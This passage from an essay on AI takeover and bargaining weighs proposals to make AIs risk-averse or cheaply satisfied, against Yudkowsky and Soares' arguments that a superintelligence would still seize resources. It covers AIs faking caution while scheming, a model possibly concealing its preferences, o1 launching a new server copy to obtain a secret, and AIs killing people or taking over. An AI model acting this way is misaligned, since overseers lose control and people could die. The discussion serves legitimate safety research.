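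Outsiders could also bribe the AI with small payments. Thornley and MacAskill answer that this AI gives more weight to an offer's credibility than to its size. If it sees a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developers and a 50% chance of getting the whole universe from a stranger, it chooses the developers. But by the same reasoning, a stranger whom it trusted more than its developers could bribe it with a few hundred dollars.

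An AI can also be too cautious. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With 0.01 in the formula, it cooperates, because cooperating has an expected utility of about 0.5 and stealing only about 0.09. With a value above about 0.072, it steals the $10, because the first few dollars supply so much of its utility that the chance of getting them matters more than the total amount.

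### Training an AI to be cautious

Thornley and MacAskill are optimistic mainly because the proposal tries to make an AI cautious without developers needing to know what it wants. If an AI learns to want paperclips, developers have failed to make it follow instructions, but they can still succeed in making it cautious, provided it values paperclips with steeply diminishing returns. Many degrees of caution would be enough for the proposal to work.

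Caution is also easy to reward correctly, because a calculator can check whether a choice between two gambles fits the formula. It is harder to judge whether a million lines of code follow an instruction. Training might make an AI cautious quickly, perhaps before it understands its situation well enough to scheme. In one cited experiment, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as cautious.

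We don't yet know whether caution learned from small gambles would extend to a decision about taking over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes choices and tested it on stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Training raised the rate at which it chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", from 2.45% to between 46% and 67%, depending on the method. That is a large change, but even the best method left about a third of the choices wrong.

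Training on a written description of the AI's character may carry over better to new kinds of question than training on worked examples. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained four models to behave as if they had just read one. When the form of the test changed, for instance by placing the choice within a larger task, the best-trained versions of two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the same models trained on worked examples. On two Gemma models, the examples worked as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious, refusing gambles that were only slightly better than the alternative. All four models also came to express a stronger preference for immediate reward.

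Current models would need training to become as risk-averse as either of Thornley and MacAskill's formulas would make them. Offered an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, an AI with either formula would give up more than 40% of the average payoff to avoid the risk. That is far more than any model Mikaelson and colleagues tested would give up at stakes of that size.

All of these were hypothetical choices in a prompt, and Fish and colleagues found that lottery answers did not predict how risky a model's advice was. Thornley and MacAskill argue that training would change the underlying goal. A rational AI that values paperclips linearly, and knows that resources convert into paperclips at a constant rate, cannot be cautious with resources, so training it to be cautious must change its goal, its beliefs or its rationality. They think the goal is the most likely to change, because mistaken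 beliefs or irrationality would hurt the AI elsewhere in training. The AI might instead learn a habit that applies only to questions that look like lotteries. An AI that was already scheming for a huge prize could also fake caution, and Thornley and MacAskill concede that developers would then be in trouble.

### Whether caution would survive reflection

An AI whose utility function makes it prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe still satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the standard money pumps don't work on it. Thornley and MacAskill make this point in reply to the objection that the preference seems foolish and an intelligent AI might reason its way out of it.

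Repetition also doesn't undermine this kind of caution. Many cautious agents refuse a single favourable gamble but would accept a long series of them, because the luck evens out. The AI with 0.01 in its formula values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38, so it would rather take a guaranteed $40. It values a hundred independent gambles of this kind at about $3,800, so it would still rather take a guaranteed $4,000. These arguments remove some reasons for an AI to abandon its caution, though it might have others, such as the preference for simpler principles that Ngo describes.

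A harder objection is that the exponential formula has an upper limit but no lower one, so very bad outcomes dominate the AI's decisions. Suppose the AI likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, and its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01s), where s is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red. The utility of 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones is about minus 485 million. Such an AI might take over the world just to prevent that outcome.

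Thornley and MacAskill answer that reducing a catastrophe is worth almost as much to this AI as preventing it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of the red paperclips, which a successful takeover would remove. If the AI rebels, it has a 10% chance of the full catastrophe. If it cooperates, it has a 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of one that it softens by spending its pay on 394 blue paperclips. The softened version is only about a fiftieth as bad, so cooperating is better by a tiny margin. A higher wage would widen the margin, but the argument depends on the AI being able to spend its pay usefully during a catastrophe. They advise against giving this utility function to an AI whose only aim is to maximize welfare, because it might refuse instructions or do something drastic to avoid a tiny risk of a terrible future.

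One critic doubted that people should want a cautious AI. A bolder one might attempt a takeover early and fail, which would be much more convincing evidence of danger than a deal made in a laboratory. Thornley answered that an AI would attempt this only if it had a real chance of succeeding, perhaps above 1%, and that this is a lot of risk to take on purpose for the sake of evidence.

### Satisfying preferences that are already cheap

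Some AIs may be easy to satisfy without being trained to be. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a March 2026 essay by Alex Mallen, considers an AI that mostly wants to help but also wants high scores. Developers could give it the high score, even on a copy of the model that they never deploy, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. Mallen compares this want to hunger, which makes honest people steal only when they have no better way to eat.

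Developers choose what to offer the AI by finding an outcome it values about as much as a 99% chance of getting what it most wants among the things that take few resources to provide. If all the AI's preferences take few resources to satisfy, it should leave the developers in control unless its chance of a successful takeover exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that they will keep providing what they offered. At 90% confidence, the threshold is about 89%.

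Redwood Research lists three ways this could fail. The AI might be surer of success than that, it might not trust the developers, or it might have other preferences that are hard to satisfy. Some preferences are also harder to satisfy than they sound. Developers can easily give an AI a high score, but the AI may want the score only because it would shape the version that developers deploy, and so give the AI lasting power.

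Satisfying the preferences that are easy to satisfy could even make an AI more dangerous if it also has some that are hard to satisfy. If nine tenths of its motivation is a desire for good scores and one tenth is a desire for power, guaranteeing good scores would let the desire for power drive most of its decisions. A satisfied AI might also become lazy, or it might do better work on tasks that nobody can check, since it would no longer gain by making bad work look good. Mallen thinks developers can measure the effect on ordinary tasks before relying on the method.

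The biggest obstacle to bargaining at present is finding out what an AI wants. Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In two attempts it denied having such preferences, though in one it reluctantly picked the donation. Either the model has no such preferences or it saw a reason not to admit them.

### Uses for everything people need

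Yudkowsky and Soares think none of this would help much with a superintelligence. They argue that a mixture of wants is insatiable if any one of them is. *Can the AI be satisfied*, another page of their book's online supplement, adds that even an AI that could run everything it cared about on one nuclear power station might want to defend its work against distant aliens until the end of time. In their view, an AI that would be content with a single galaxy would still start by digging up Earth, because that is the easiest way to begin. It might also kill people to stop them from building a rival.

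On this view, it hardly matters what the AI is making, since giant mechanical clocks need metal and energy just as squiggles do. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares the sunlight people would be asking for to a share of a billionaire's fortune. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77. Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it, because being able to afford a gift isn't a reason to make it.

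Trade might give an AI a reason to avoid conflict with people, and here the composition of its goal matters. An AI that wants paperclips and paper together, and has a hundred paperclips but no paper, would give up nearly all of its paperclips for one sheet, while an AI that only counts paperclips would give up none. So people who controlled a scarce ingredient could get very good terms from the first AI. Yudkowsky replies that Arnault pays $77 for a biscuit only if he can't get it for less elsewhere, and a superintelligence could presumably make its own paper or take it.

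Yudkowsky also expects companies to select against AIs that are easily satisfied. If OpenAI built one that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He points to OpenAI's o1 model, which found that the server it was supposed to break into had failed to start, and got the secret it was looking for by starting a new copy of the server. That shows persistence at a task, which is different from wanting more resources. Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI can have one without the other, because a utility function describes which gambles an AI will take, not how hard it will work for the next dollar.

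The fact that an AI would give up few resources by sparing Earth can also support a more hopeful conclusion. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99%. If the gain is that small, an AI with even a slight concern for people would spare them. A pure count of squiggles includes no such concern. An AI with a hundred drives has more chances of having it, but also more chances of having a drive that harms people, so it is hard to say whether more drives would make people safer.

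Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different AIs. Thornley, MacAskill and Mallen mainly discuss AIs that could lose a fight, while Yudkowsky and Soares mainly discuss AIs that could not lose one.

| Appetite for resources | Payment is more likely than a successful takeover | Takeover is almost certain to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A little is nearly enough | small, credible payments can buy cooperation | may take control to secure what it has, and people may die as a side effect |
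| Diminishing returns with no limit | a fully trusted offer could be a tiny share of the universe, but still more than anyone can pay now | takes what it can reach unless it cares about people |
| Linear | even a one-in-a-million chance of takeover is worth a millionth of the universe | takes what it can reach unless it cares about people |

An AI's appetite for resources therefore matters most while the AI is still weak enough to fail. At that stage, developers would have to rely on monitoring and restrictions to control a linear AI, because they could not offer it enough to secure its cooperation.

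### Whether an alien future could be worth something

If an AI took over, the structure of its goal might still affect how good the future was. A universe of identical squiggles seems worthless to almost everyone, but some people might find value in the more varied universe that an AI with many interacting preferences would build.

In 2023, Soares wrote a parable against this hope. He and Yudkowsky reprint it in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. An engineer is reassured because he expects an AI's values to be complex, and he values complexity. The AI then kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The shows are complex in the technical sense, since no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is there to watch them and the AI feels nothing.

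Yudkowsky and Soares say they would welcome strange civilizations and care about minds with values nothing like their own. But they argue that most possible minds would not share this tolerance, and that a superintelligence without it would use up the resources from which other civilizations could have grown. They also doubt that it would be conscious, or that it would want to create flourishing minds even if it were.

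Others are less troubled by the prospect of being replaced. The page quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and humans turned out not to be the final form of intelligent life. According to the *New York Times*, Google's co-founder Larry Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete and the best to win, and called Elon Musk a "specieist" for objecting. Both Sutton and Page seem to assume that the successors would have lives worth caring about, but in Soares's parable they do not.

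The parable is convincing about complexity, since it is hard to prefer an intricate pattern to a simple one if nobody experiences either. But it assumes that the AI has no feelings and creates nothing that has them. An AI with many drives could want company, or curious minds to talk to, and its future might then contain a great deal of value. It could equally want minds that suffer, which would make its future worse than one of squiggles.
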